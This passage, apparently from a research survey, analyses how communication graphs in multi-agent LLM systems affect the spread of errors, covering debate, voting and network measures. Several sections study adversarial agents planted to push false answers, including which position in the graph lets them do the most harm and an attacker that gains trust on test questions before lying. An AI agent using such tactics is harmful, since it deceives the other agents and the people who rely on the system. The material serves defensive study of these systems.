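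The results varied by model. On COMPAS, letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering cut the share of changed decisions to 5% or less in every structure, so there was little difference between structures to rank. Qwen3.5-9B gave different answers 16% to 39% of the time even without a biased message, so the effect of bias in the chain could not be distinguished from ordinary variation. The larger Gemma model changed its decisions in sequential networks, but mostly away from the bias. In the browser experiments, whether the mesh or the star ranked higher depended on the model.

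Only Chataigner and colleagues varied the position of a bad member, and the star's place in the ranking depended on that position. With one biased outer agent, Qwen3-8B's star was about as stable as the dense networks, but with a biased centre it was closer to the chain. A biased centre changed about 22% of the star's final decisions, while a biased outer agent changed almost none. If each of the five agents is equally likely to send the biased message, the average is about 4%. That average is relevant to accidents, but an attacker who can choose which agent to corrupt would choose the centre, so the relevant figure for malice is 22%.

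## Network measures as predictors of how false claims spread

In the bias experiments, the star could be among the safest structures or the riskier ones, depending on which agent was biased. A number computed from the graph might predict better than a label, because it can reflect the faulty agent's position and differ between networks that share a label. Both are available before the system runs.

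### Four measures on five agents

An agent's degree is the number of links it has. In a star of five agents, the hub has degree 4 and each outer agent has degree 1, while every agent in a fully connected network of five has degree 4. Path length is the fewest links a message must cross to get from one agent to another. In the star, it is 1 between the hub and an outer agent, and 2 between two outer agents. A network's efficiency is the average of 1 divided by the path length over all pairs of agents, which is 0.7 for this star and 1 for the fully connected network.

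Bavelas based his measure of centrality on distances. Eigenvector centrality instead makes each agent's value proportional to the sum of its neighbours' values, so a link to a well-connected agent counts for more. In the five-agent star, the hub's value is twice an outer agent's. Researchers usually scale the values so that their squares add to 1, which gives 0.71 for the hub and 0.35 for each outer agent. In the fully connected network, every agent has a value of 0.45.

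The spectral gap is a property of the whole network. Suppose that in every round each agent replaces its view with the average of its neighbours' views. In the fully connected network, each agent's distance from the group average shrinks to a quarter of its previous size. The spectral gap is 1 minus the fraction of the most persistent disagreement that survives a round, so here it is 0.75. In the star, if the hub starts at 0 and the others at 1, they swap views every round and never agree, so the gap is 0. (In matrix terms, the gap is the difference in absolute value between the two largest eigenvalues of the averaging matrix.)

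### Five graphs and one attacker

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how false claims spread through five graphs of six agents. The paper first appeared online in 2024, and most of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the scores are dated. One agent was an attacker, told to defend a wrong answer and explain why anyone who disagreed was mistaken.

All agents first answered alone. In each of nine further turns, they read their neighbours' latest answers and reasons, then answered again. The score is the average accuracy of the five honest agents. There is no vote, judge or last speaker, so differences in the aggregation rule can't explain the results.

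The table shows accuracy in the last turn, with the points lost compared with the same graph without an attacker in parentheses:

| Graph | Links | Facts | Commonsense questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 84.2 (9.5) | 65.4 (0.4) | 83.7 (3.9) |
| Cycle | 6 | 78.2 (13.7) | 61.4 (2.9) | 83.9 (4.9) |
| Binary tree | 5 | 75.0 (17.6) | 57.5 (5.4) | 83.0 (4.6) |
| Star | 10 | 66.8 (26.1) | 53.5 (13.1) | 84.8 (4.6) |
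| Complete | 15 | 80.4 (13.1) | 58.3 (5.5) | 85.8 (3.5) |

The paper's best-known figure is a 29.7% relative fall in the star network's performance on the fact-checking task, from 95.0% in the first turn to 66.8% in the last.

The structure made little difference in maths, where agents could check one another's working. In the complete graph, maths accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.6% over the first three turns before it declined, so agents must have passed on corrections as well as the false answer. Factual answers were easier to attack. In one conversation with two attackers, an honest agent first accepted the statement that energy cannot be created or destroyed, but by the fourth turn it had rejected the statement as false because an attacker had argued that it was misleading without a mention that energy changes form.

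The choice of model mattered more than the graph. When Yu and colleagues repeated the fact-checking task with Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy fell from 78% to 29% in the chain and from 76% to 9% in the star. The chain was still best and the star still worst, but the Claude 3 Haiku chain did far worse than the GPT-4o-mini star.

The attacker was also much more effective when defending false claims than when defending crude stereotypes, which the honest agents rejected almost every time in all five graphs.

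### A star with ten links

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable, and they class the star as highly connected. This is puzzling because a plain star of six agents has 5 links, the minimum needed to connect six agents.

The puzzle arises because the measures they report for their star fit a different graph. They give its efficiency as 0.833 and the attacker's eigenvector centrality as 0.544, but a plain star with the attacker at the hub would have values of 0.667 and 0.707. The reported values fit a graph in which the hub has a link to each of the five outer agents and the outer agents also form a ring. This graph has 10 links and a density of 0.67. Graph theorists call it a wheel, but Leavitt used that name for the plain star. The 29.7% fall therefore comes from placing the attacker at the hub of this graph, not at the hub of a plain star.

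Even with the right graph, the number of links does not explain the results. The complete graph has three times as many links as the tree but ended with higher accuracy on all three tasks. It also ended with higher accuracy than the star, which has fewer links.

A better explanation is the share of an agent's incoming messages that come from the attacker. Each outer agent in this star hears from the attacker at the hub and two honest agents. The attacker's share is smaller in the complete graph, where each honest agent hears from the attacker and four honest agents. Removing the star's outer ring would reduce connectivity, but it would also leave the outer agents hearing only from the attacker, which would probably make the attack more effective.

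With two attackers, the complete graph loses much of this protection. Its accuracy on facts fell to 58.5%, just above the star's 57.0%, while the chain scored 81.4%. The claim about connectivity fits these results better, although the tree scored only 63.4% with as few links as the chain. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) sets two requirements for the choice of graph. The agents must be reliable when nobody is attacking, and errors must die out, but adding a link can help meet one requirement while making the other harder to meet.

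### A good predictor with a minus sign

Yu and colleagues also checked whether three measures could rank the graphs by final accuracy. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Measure | Facts | Commonsense | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the network | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Eigenvector centrality of the attacker | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
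| Share of shortest paths open to the attacker | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

They conclude that measures computed from the graph predict safety poorly, and that only the third, which they devised themselves, is somewhat useful. But the second measure should have a negative value, because a more central attacker should leave the honest agents less accurate. The value of −0.9 is the strongest possible here, since the attackers in the cycle and the complete graph have the same centrality, 0.408. On two of the three tasks, ranking the graphs by the attacker's centrality put all the remaining pairs in the right order.

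The third measure appears to have the opposite sign convention. Its tau on the facts task, recalculated from the published values, is −0.7 instead of 0.7, so eigenvector centrality was the better predictor on that task.

For one task, the chance of ordering five graphs with one tie correctly at random is 1 in 60. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because centrality was chosen as the best of several measures after the results were known, and both successes involve the same five graphs.

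### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

A model of how agents change their minds could show why centrality might work. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed one for people in 1990, and Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied it to language-model agents. Each agent's new belief is a weighted average of its starting view, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs:

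new belief = γ × starting view + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs].

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its starting view, and α is its reluctance to move from its current belief. The weights in the last term represent how much attention it pays to each neighbour. With γ = 0, this becomes an older model by Morris DeGroot.

Suppose one of five agents, the liar, always asserts a false claim, represented by 0. The other four start at 1, the truth. Each gives a weight of 0.3 to its starting view and 0.7 to the plain average of its neighbours' views, so γ = 0.3 and α = 0.

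In a star with the liar at the hub, the outer agents receive only the false claim, so each settles at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30.

In a fully connected network, each honest agent hears from the liar and three honest agents. If the honest agents settle at x, then x = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3x/4, which gives x ≈ 0.63.

If the liar is an outer agent of the star, only the hub hears it directly. Let the hub settle at c and the three honest outer agents at l. Then

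c = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3l/4 and l = 0.3 + 0.7c.

The solution is c ≈ 0.72 and l ≈ 0.81, so the honest agents average about 0.79. The fully connected network does better than one star and worse than the other, even though both stars have the same graph. If each agent is equally likely to be the liar, the star averages 0.69 and does slightly better than the fully connected network.

The table adds a chain with links in both directions:

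| Network and position of the liar | Liar's degree | Average path length from the liar | Liar's eigenvector centrality | Average honest belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, hub | 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Chain, middle | 2 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chain, second place | 2 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Fully connected | 4 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Star, outer agent | 1 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Chain, end | 1 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.82 |

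The hub of the star and an agent in the fully connected network have the same degree and path length, but their outcomes are 0.30 and 0.63. Eigenvector centrality ranks all six cases correctly except for one near-tie, because it reflects how few other neighbours the liar's listeners have. In this model at least, a measure that depends on both the graph and the liar's position predicts the outcome much better than a structure label does.

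The outcome also depends heavily on γ. Abedini and colleagues show that if honest agents give no weight to their starting views, a single agent that never changes its view will eventually bring all the others to that view in any connected network. The network's structure then affects only how long this takes.

### Do language-model agents behave this way?

Abedini and colleagues compared the model with conversations among agents running on six language models. The agents answered multiple-choice questions on commonsense and on choosing software tools, and reported a probability for each option after every round. The agents did not use the equation, and the researchers fitted its parameters to the reported probabilities afterwards.

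The fit was close, with R² between 0.851 and 0.982, where 1 would be perfect. R² was lower, between 0.766 and 0.968, when the parameters were fitted to the starting answers and the first seven rounds and then used to predict the last three. Ministral 3 14B was the hardest to predict in this test.

This is a real forecast, but an easy one, because beliefs often settle within ten rounds. A forecast of no change after round seven might also do well, and would be a fairer baseline than zero. The test also covers later rounds of the same conversations, not new graphs. A designer who hasn't run the system doesn't have these parameters.

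A second test, closer to what a designer needs, checks whether the theory predicts which position is most dangerous. If the honest agents are equally susceptible, the equations imply that an attacker does the most harm at the hub of a star, less in a fully connected network, and least as an outer agent of a star. With six agents, the attacker turned 65% of initially correct answers wrong from the hub, 33% in the fully connected network and 24% as an outer agent. These figures are averages over models, tasks and sets of instructions, and cover only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) also uses eigenvector centrality to identify the most dangerous position. In a star built with CrewAI, errors planted in the hub infected 6.29 times as many agents as errors planted in a worker.

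The choice of model matters about as much as position. With one fixed set of instructions and no defence, the attack success rate averaged over the three arrangements was 9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 49% for Ministral 3 14B.

How much attention agents pay to one another also matters, and the graph does not show it. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) separates the messages an agent can see from the influence they actually have. In one of Abedini and colleagues' defences, the system's owner tests each agent on ten questions and puts a trust score next to all its messages. This cut the attacker's success rate for GPT-5 mini from 19% to 2% without changing any links. The rate rose to 83% on the same graphs when the attacker answered the test questions correctly to gain trust and lied only afterwards.

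Other researchers have found a more mixed fit. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), groups of five agents mostly followed the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but those running on Mistral Large fitted it poorly. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that agents do not reach the agreement that DeGroot's simpler model predicts.

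*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) raises a more basic problem. If every new belief is an average of existing ones, no agent can become more confident in the right answer than the most confident agent was at the start. Some model families stayed within this limit, but in others belief in the right answer exceeded it. Averaging can't represent a new argument that convinces everyone, yet such arguments are much of the reason to let agents talk.

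### Moving the attacker in NetSafe

NetSafe provides a rough test of the model on graphs that were not used to fit its parameters. With the same weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the model gives an average honest belief of 0.86 in the chain, 0.73 in the cycle, 0.68 in both the complete graph and the tree, and 0.56 in the star with a ring. Before rounding, the complete graph is just ahead of the tree, so the order matches the commonsense results, but those two swap places if both weights are 0.5. On facts, the model misorders one pair, the cycle and the complete graph. It fails on maths, where it ranks the chain first but the chain came fourth.

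Yu and colleagues also moved the attacker within some of the graphs, using the commonsense questions. The last two columns compare the model's prediction with what happened:

| Attacker's position | Eigenvector centrality | Predicted belief | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, end | 0.23 | 0.86 | 65.4% |
| Chain, second place | 0.42 | 0.72 | 67.5% |
| Star with ring, hub | 0.54 | 0.56 | 53.5% |
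| Star with ring, outer agent | 0.38 | 0.73 | 55.5% |

Accuracy was slightly higher with the attacker second in the chain than at the end, although the network measures predicted more harm from second place. Moving the attacker off the hub of the star raised accuracy by only two points, when it should have made the star about as safe as the cycle, where accuracy was 61.4%.

Both the model and eigenvector centrality ranked the five original graphs well on this task, but both did badly when only the position changed. The differences are small and may be partly noise.

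### Predictions from the whole graph

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tried to predict three kinds of failure from the graph alone. They used the successor representation, a tool from reinforcement learning. Let P be the matrix in which each agent averages over its neighbours. The successor representation is

M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

It adds up influence along routes of every length and discounts each extra step. (This γ is a discount of 0.9, unrelated to the γ in the opinion model.)

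They calculated three numbers from M. The spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue, was supposed to predict how far errors build up. The spectral gap, this time calculated from M instead of P, was supposed to predict how fast agents come to agree. The condition number, which compares the most and the least that M can stretch a change, was supposed to predict how much a change in the input alters the final result.

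To test this, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B updated a small record 12 times by following fixed arithmetic rules. Each structure had 100 trials:

| | Chain | Mesh | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 12 | 4 | 4 and a judge |
| Model calls per trial | 12 | 96 | 60 |
| How each step's result is chosen | one agent's answer | majority vote after a second look | judge |
| Spectral radius | 1 | 10 | 10 |
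| Total error | 2,094 | 1,241 | 1,184 |
| Spectral gap of M | 0 | 9.23 | 9.00 |
| Change in disagreement (negative means agreement grows) | 0.27 | −1.66 | −3.44 |
| Condition number | 9.95 | 13.00 | 28.61 |
| Effect of a changed input | 238 | 247 | 444 |

The chain had the lowest spectral radius but the largest error, the opposite of what that measure predicts. The spectral gap correctly ranked the chain worst but reversed the order of the mesh and the star. The condition number matched the observed order exactly, and Parks and Alharthi recommend calculating it first.

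Three items fall into a given order by chance one time in six. With three independent measures, at least one would match that order by chance about 42% of the time. Parks and Alharthi acknowledge that three ranks have essentially no statistical power.

The perfect match also depends on the difference between the chain and the mesh, which is 9.6 with a standard error of about 27. The finding that the star was the most sensitive to a changed input is well supported, but the order of the chain and the mesh could easily be the reverse.

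The agreement test has a different problem. Only one agent in a chain works at each step, so it has no other agent to disagree with. The chain's "disagreement" score is the distance from the correct answer, which the other two scores don't measure.

The systems compared also differed in more than their graphs. The mesh made eight times as many model calls as the chain, and each structure used a different method to select its results. The condition number also depends on the number of agents. With 12 agents in each structure, it would be 10.8 for the mesh, much closer to the chain's 9.95, and about 58 for the star. With 14 or more agents, the chain's value would be higher than the mesh's, so the predicted order would change even though the labels stayed the same.

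Parks and Alharthi attribute the spectral radius's failure as a predictor to random mistakes. Each agent in the chain passes its mistakes on, whereas the star and the mesh combine four answers at every step. If the mistakes are independent and the answers are averaged, this should halve the error. The chain's error was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's, fairly close to the expected factor of two.

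This explanation is sensible, but it relies on how many answers the system combines, which is a property of the aggregation rule. The corrected measure derived from it doesn't solve the problem either. It still includes the spectral radius as a factor, so its value is 1 for the chain and at least 5 for the other two, and the chain again looks the safest.

The experiment altered a number at the start rather than having an agent keep repeating a falsehood. These three measures also describe the graph as a whole, so their values are the same whichever agent is lying. They therefore can't distinguish a liar at the hub of a star from one at its edge, although honest agents ended at 0.30 in the first case and 0.79 in the second.

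## Sparse and dense communication in debate

Debate is a convenient setting for studying density, because all the agents do the same job and each could answer the question alone. The experiments below mostly have no deliberately faulty agent, so the errors that spread are ordinary mistakes. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent answers independently. Agents running on the same model still differ, because the model samples its words at random.
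2. Each agent reads the latest answers and reasoning of the agents it has links to.
3. Each agent answers again and may change its mind. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A majority vote over the last answers gives the result.

The topology affects only step 2. In the standard version, every agent reads every other agent's output, which takes a lot of compute because the text each agent has to read grows with the number of agents.

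### Six agents at four densities

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tests whether debate needs all these links by comparing four graphs of six agents, from fully connected down to a ring in which each agent reads only two neighbours. GPT-3.5 answered the text questions and GPT-4o answered those with images, so the scores are dated.

| Density | Answers read per round | Algebra | School maths | Maths with images | Input tokens saved |
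|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 64.0% | 84.5% | 58.2% | – |
| 0.8 | 4 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 57.8% | 9–15% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 55.4% | 20–29% |
| 0.4 (ring) | 2 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 59.4% | 33–44% |

The design isolates the effect of the links well. Li and colleagues generated one set of first answers and reused it for all four graphs, so chance differences in those answers could not favour any graph. Within each graph, every agent also has the same number of links, so no agent acts as a hub.

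Accuracy neither rises nor falls steadily with density. Of the four densities, 0.6 gave the lowest accuracy on algebra and on maths with images, and the highest on school maths. Each test had only 100 questions, so most of these gaps amount to a few questions. The evidence for the saving in tokens is much stronger, and the saving came without any clear loss of accuracy.

Further tests used groups in which the agents ran on different models and some agents had more links than others. These groups did better when the stronger models had the more central positions.

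### Links carry corrections and errors alike

A link between two agents that disagree can spread either the right answer or a wrong one. Suppose that across each such link, the wrong agent adopts the right answer with a small probability c, and the right agent adopts the wrong answer with a small probability w. If four of six agents are right, a fully connected network has 4 × 2 = 8 such links, so the expected change in the number of right agents after one round is 8(c − w). The ring has 3.2 such links on average, so its expected change is 3.2(c − w).

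More links therefore make the change larger, but its direction depends on whether right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. In this simple model, the best density is always the highest or the lowest. A density in between can be best only if there is some other effect, such as agents giving way once several others agree or losing track when they have too much to read.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report such an optimum in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They ran six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and collected 500 questions that the system got right and 500 that it got wrong. They instructed one agent to give a wrong answer on the first set, gave one agent the right answer on the second, and checked whether the system's final answer flipped.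 Because they changed only one agent, a flip shows that agent's causal influence under that communication graph, unless it came from random variation between runs.

They repeated this on graphs ranging from fully connected to a chain. Planted errors had the most influence in the fully connected graph and up to 19% less in the chain. Planted right answers also had the most influence in the fully connected graph, 10.5% more than in the chain. With no planted errors or answers, accuracy was highest in moderately dense graphs.

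The percentages are values of an index, not the share of answers that flipped. The index divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links, then averages over agents. If every planted answer flipped the result, the chain would score 0.80 and the fully connected graph 0.45. Influence therefore rises more steeply with density than the index does.

Denser communication spreads both errors and good ideas, so these two trends alone don't explain why performance peaks at moderate density. The net effect also depends on how many answers are right to begin with. A system that is right on 80% of questions has four times as many correct answers that an error could spoil as wrong answers that a good idea could fix, and the ratio is reversed for a system that is right on 20%. The best density probably varies with the difficulty of the task and the strength of the model, so "moderately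 sparse" may be a poor rule to carry over from GPT-3.5 to a newer model.

There is also a problem with the word "complete". In the formal setup, links run in one direction only, so the complete graph is the arrangement that the calibration study by Huang and colleagues calls a chain. In a later comparison on GPT-4o, Shen and colleagues list this complete graph separately from LLM-Debate, in which all agents first answer alone and then read everyone's previous answers:

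| Fixed structure | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 88.3% | 84.5% |
| Tree | 85.2% | 83.4% |
| Random graph | 86.9% | 85.3% |
| Complete graph | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 91.4% | 87.5% |

The complete graph has the lowest average and LLM-Debate the highest, although both let information pass between every pair of agents. Their averages differ by more than those of any two of the first four rows. The last row suggests that the order of speaking matters more than density, although the first four rows alone would suggest that density is harmful.

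### Combining a sparse and a dense graph

Shen and colleagues used their finding to build EIB-Learner (for "error–insight balanced"), a program that creates a new graph for each question. It first turns the question and the agents' role descriptions into vectors. Two graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph, then process these vectors. One uses the chain to imitate a system that limits the spread of errors, and the other uses the fully connected graph to imitate one that spreads good ideas.

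Each network gives every pair of agents a score between 0 and 1. A third, smaller network uses the question to weight the two sets of scores. EIB-Learner then uses the weighted scores as the probabilities of including each link. It trains on 40 or 60 questions, raising the probability of graphs that led to right answers.

EIB-Learner averaged 91.4% over the six tests, compared with 90.0% for the best earlier graph-designing program and 85.3% for random graphs. On MMLU, it beat the best earlier program by three questions out of 153. On the three tests used to study its parts, removing the chain network lowered the average from 91.1% to 89.3%, and removing the fully connected network lowered it to 87.5%. Both networks help, but using two also makes the model larger, which may explain some of the gain.

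A test with an adversarial prompt in one agent fits the theory less well. EIB-Learner lost only 1.2 points, but the chain and the tree were among the structures with large losses, which reached 11.8 points. If sparse graphs limit the spread of errors, the chain should have been one of the most robust.

Shen and colleagues also found that two earlier programs for pruning links balanced errors and good ideas no better than random graphs of moderate density. Random links are therefore a baseline that any designed graph ought to beat, and whether designed graphs do so is the main question about debate in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026).

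### Twenty agents with and without communication

Li and colleagues also tested a baseline without any links, a vote over independently sampled answers. It scored 60% on algebra, 80% on school maths and 53% on maths with images, below all four of their graphs. In the calibration study, Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a larger and more varied group of 20 agents, which combined four models from different developers with five styles of prompt. They used the same pool of agents, sampling temperature and final vote in every structure. However, their tree has places for only 15 of the agents, and the caption of the accuracy table implies panels of matched size without giving the size. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of agents backing an answer and how often answers with that much support are right.

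| Structure | Trivia | Common misconceptions | Expert questions | School maths | Hard reasoning | Overall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 83.7% | 20.0% | 41.5% | 94.7% | 72.5% | 62.4% | 18.0 |
| Debate, one exchange | 84.0% | 23.7% | 46.9% | 94.7% | 76.0% | 65.0% | 14.6 |
| Chain | 82.7% | 20.7% | 46.3% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 63.8% | 19.5 |
| Hub and spokes | 84.0% | 20.3% | 42.9% | 95.3% | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.6 |
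| Tree | 83.0% | 19.7% | 41.5% | 95.0% | 70.1% | 61.8% | 14.8 |

The overall scores of the five structures are within 3.2 points of one another, while scores on the five tests range from about 20% to 95%. The test therefore predicts scores well here, while the structure alone is nearly useless for predicting them. Debate has the best overall score, but it makes twice as many model calls as independent voting.

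The baseline also lets us separate the gain due to voting from the gain due to communication. In the full panels of 20, a single agent scored 54.7% on average and an independent vote scored 64.3%, a gain of 9.6 points. Choosing the best structure for each test raised the score to 66.4%, another 2.1 points. Even this small gain overstates the benefit of communication, because the best structures were chosen after the results were known.

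Communication often made individual agents more accurate but improved the group's vote little or not at all. On trivia, debate raised the average agent's accuracy by 7.4 points and the vote's accuracy by only 0.3. On school maths, the gains were 5.9 and 0 points. The individual and group figures may not cover exactly the same questions. The gap likely arises because debate persuades agents in the minority to join a majority that was already right.

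In the hub-and-spoke system, 19 of the 20 agents read no other answers, just as in the baseline, so its results give an estimate of how many answers change by chance. On common misconceptions, 23% of the agents that had been right in the baseline run were wrong in the hub-and-spoke run. The chain's figure on that test was 32%, which implies that reading other answers accounts for about 9 of those 32 points.

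Structure made more difference to calibration. Without communication, wrong agents tend to give different wrong answers, so an answer with modest support is often right, and vote share understates reliability. In a chain, agents may settle on the same wrong answer, causing vote share to overstate reliability. Huang and colleagues estimate that the chain raised the correlation between two agents' errors by 0.18, debate by 0.12, the tree by 0.07 and the hub by 0.01. Running two agents on the same model raised it by 0.10, and giving them the same style of prompt raised it by 0.01.

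Debate has the lowest calibration error even though its errors are highly correlated, so calibration error doesn't simply follow this order. When vote share understates accuracy, some extra agreement raises it toward the true value.

### The case for voting without debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, go further and argue that debate by itself does not raise the agents' expected accuracy. Their model represents an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 4 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 4/5. In every round, an agent reads n answers, including its own, and for each one adds 1 to the matching count.

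Let a be the count for the right answer and A the total, so that the agent's current belief is p = a/A. If the agents it reads are right with average probability p, it can expect np right answers. Its expected belief after the round is then

(a + np)/(A + n) = (pA + np)/(A + n) = p.

A debate may go well or badly, but the expected belief stays where it started. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

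The result depends on two assumptions. One, about the graph, is that the agents an agent reads have on average the same belief as it does. This is true for identical agents in a fully connected network. But in a ring of four where only agent 1 starts out right, agent 3 doesn't read agent 1 and ends the first round with a belief of 1/5, while its neighbours are at 2/5. Its belief is then expected to rise towards theirs, so the theorem no longer applies.

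This exception doesn't help on average, because Agent 3 is just as likely to have neighbours that lower its belief. Each new belief is a weighted average of beliefs whose expected value is p, so identical agents keep the expected belief p in every graph when we average over all possible first answers. In this model, therefore, no topology can make the average agent more accurate.

The other assumption, about persuasion, matters much more. Agents in the model count answers without judging the reasons for them, so a right answer is as persuasive as a wrong one (c = w in the earlier notation). People who favour debate expect good arguments to win more often than bad ones, which the model rules out. The theorem therefore shows that debate can help only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, and only experiments can show whether this is true of real agents.

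Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy:

| System | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Fully connected, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Fully connected, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Ring, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Ring, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
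| Central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The vote scored highest with both Qwen and Llama, and it used fewer model calls than any of the debates. With a 32-billion-parameter model and with GPT-4, it scored about the same as the best debate. Much of the vote's lead with Qwen comes from 100 arithmetic problems, on which it scored 99% and two rounds of fully connected debate scored 76%. These two systems tied at about 73% on the other six sets. With Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points when the arithmetic problems are excluded.

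As evidence for the martingale model, Choi and colleagues show that the agents' average accuracy stays nearly flat over five rounds. But the series seems to start after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic problems right, while agents in a debate averaged 54% in round 1 and 49% in round 5. On school maths, the figures were 87%, 77% and 73%. If the agents updated as the martingale model assumes, the first exchange should not have changed their average either. Debate lowered accuracy in these cases, which is a reason to prefer voting but does not support the theory behind that preference.

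Why did earlier researchers, including Li and colleagues, find that debate beat a vote? Part of the answer may be how they extracted the final answers from the agents' text. On school maths, Choi and colleagues scored their systems with an earlier extraction method and with their own, which requires a fixed format:

| Extraction method | One agent | Vote | Debate, 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 66.2% | 67.0% | 75.3% |
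| Fixed format | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |

Debate appears to add eight points to the vote with the earlier method, but it loses five with the fixed format. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened in Li and colleagues' experiment, but a scoring fault can clearly shift results by more than the density effects they measured.

The calibration study is partial evidence on the other side, since one exchange of answers added 2.6 points to an independent vote, and 5.4 on expert questions. Its agents ran on four different models, whereas Choi and colleagues mostly used copies of one, and agents with different knowledge have more information to exchange. When Choi and colleagues gave their agents different personas, which is a weaker kind of diversity than different models, fully connected debate beat the vote on medical questions (84.2% to 82.4%) but lost on school maths (80.3% to 93.7%).

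They also tried to make right answers more persuasive. When agents could not change their answer after getting it right, average accuracy after five rounds of fully connected debate rose to 82.9%, well above the vote. This requires knowing the right answer, so it is only an upper limit. A practical substitute let agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. It reached 76.3% with two rounds, still slightly below the vote.

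### What is left for the graph to predict

If identical agents count answers as Choi and colleagues assume, the graph can still affect the vote, because it determines how similar the agents' answers become. Take five agents, each with counts of 4 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, and a yes-or-no question. The model gives these results for a single round:

| | Average agent | Majority vote |
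|---|---|---|
| No debate | 80% | 94.2% |
| Ring | 80% | 93.2% |
| Fully connected | 80% | 92.0% |

Debate lowers the vote's accuracy even though the average agent is as accurate as before, because agents that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. The ring loses less accuracy because its agents read fewer of the same answers. This could explain why sparse debate often matches dense debate even though it is no better at spreading good ideas. It also predicts that density should hardly matter. The difference here is about one point, which few of these experiments could detect.

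The graph matters more when the agents differ in ability, because it determines whose answers the others read. This fits Li and colleagues' observation about putting the stronger models at the centre, but to apply it a designer has to know which agents are strong as well as the shape of the network.

In the calibration study, at least one of the five structures gave the right answer 73.4% of the time, while choosing the best structure for each test gave 65.2%. This gap doesn't show that different questions suit different structures, because five runs of the same structure would also contain a right answer more often than one run would. Huang and colleagues ran all five structures and kept the answer with the highest confidence under their calibration method, which raised accuracy to 67.2%. This takes several times the computation of running one structure, and it selects among finished answers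 rather than predicting performance from the structure.

Voting helps little when no agent can answer alone. In Leavitt's symbol puzzle, for example, a vote before any messages were sent would only have counted guesses. Nearly all the evidence on debate comes from exam questions and does not cover such tasks.

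## Adding agents under different structures

An independent vote is the simplest system to enlarge, because each new agent only adds one more answer. If each agent is right more than half the time on every yes-or-no question, and the agents err independently, accuracy rises with the number of agents. But most sets of questions include some that a model usually gets wrong, and adding agents makes the vote less accurate on those.

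### Voting on easy and hard questions

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. A single agent scores 60%. With five agents, a majority vote is right on 94% of the easy half and 32% of the hard half, so the score rises to 63%. Adding more agents helps little on the easy questions and keeps reducing accuracy on the hard ones, so the score falls toward 50%.

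The table gives the percentage of correct votes for this mix and three others:

| Chance that one agent is right | 1 agent | 3 | 5 | 7 | 21 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every question | 80.0 | 89.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 0.4 on every question | 40.0 | 35.2 | 31.7 | 29.0 | 17.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 on half, 0.4 on half | 60.0 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 50 |
| 0.6 on half, 0.1 on half | 35.0 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 41.3 | 50 |

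The structure is the same in every row, yet the score can rise, fall, or change direction partway.

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, two extra votes can change the outcome only when the existing vote is as close as possible. Such close votes become rarer as the group grows, and this happens faster on questions where the agents mostly agree. In the 0.8 and 0.4 mix, those are the easy questions, so the gains on them shrink faster than the losses on the hard ones.

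If a share α of the questions is easy, with probability p₁ of a right answer, and the rest are hard, with probability p₂, the best number of agents is about

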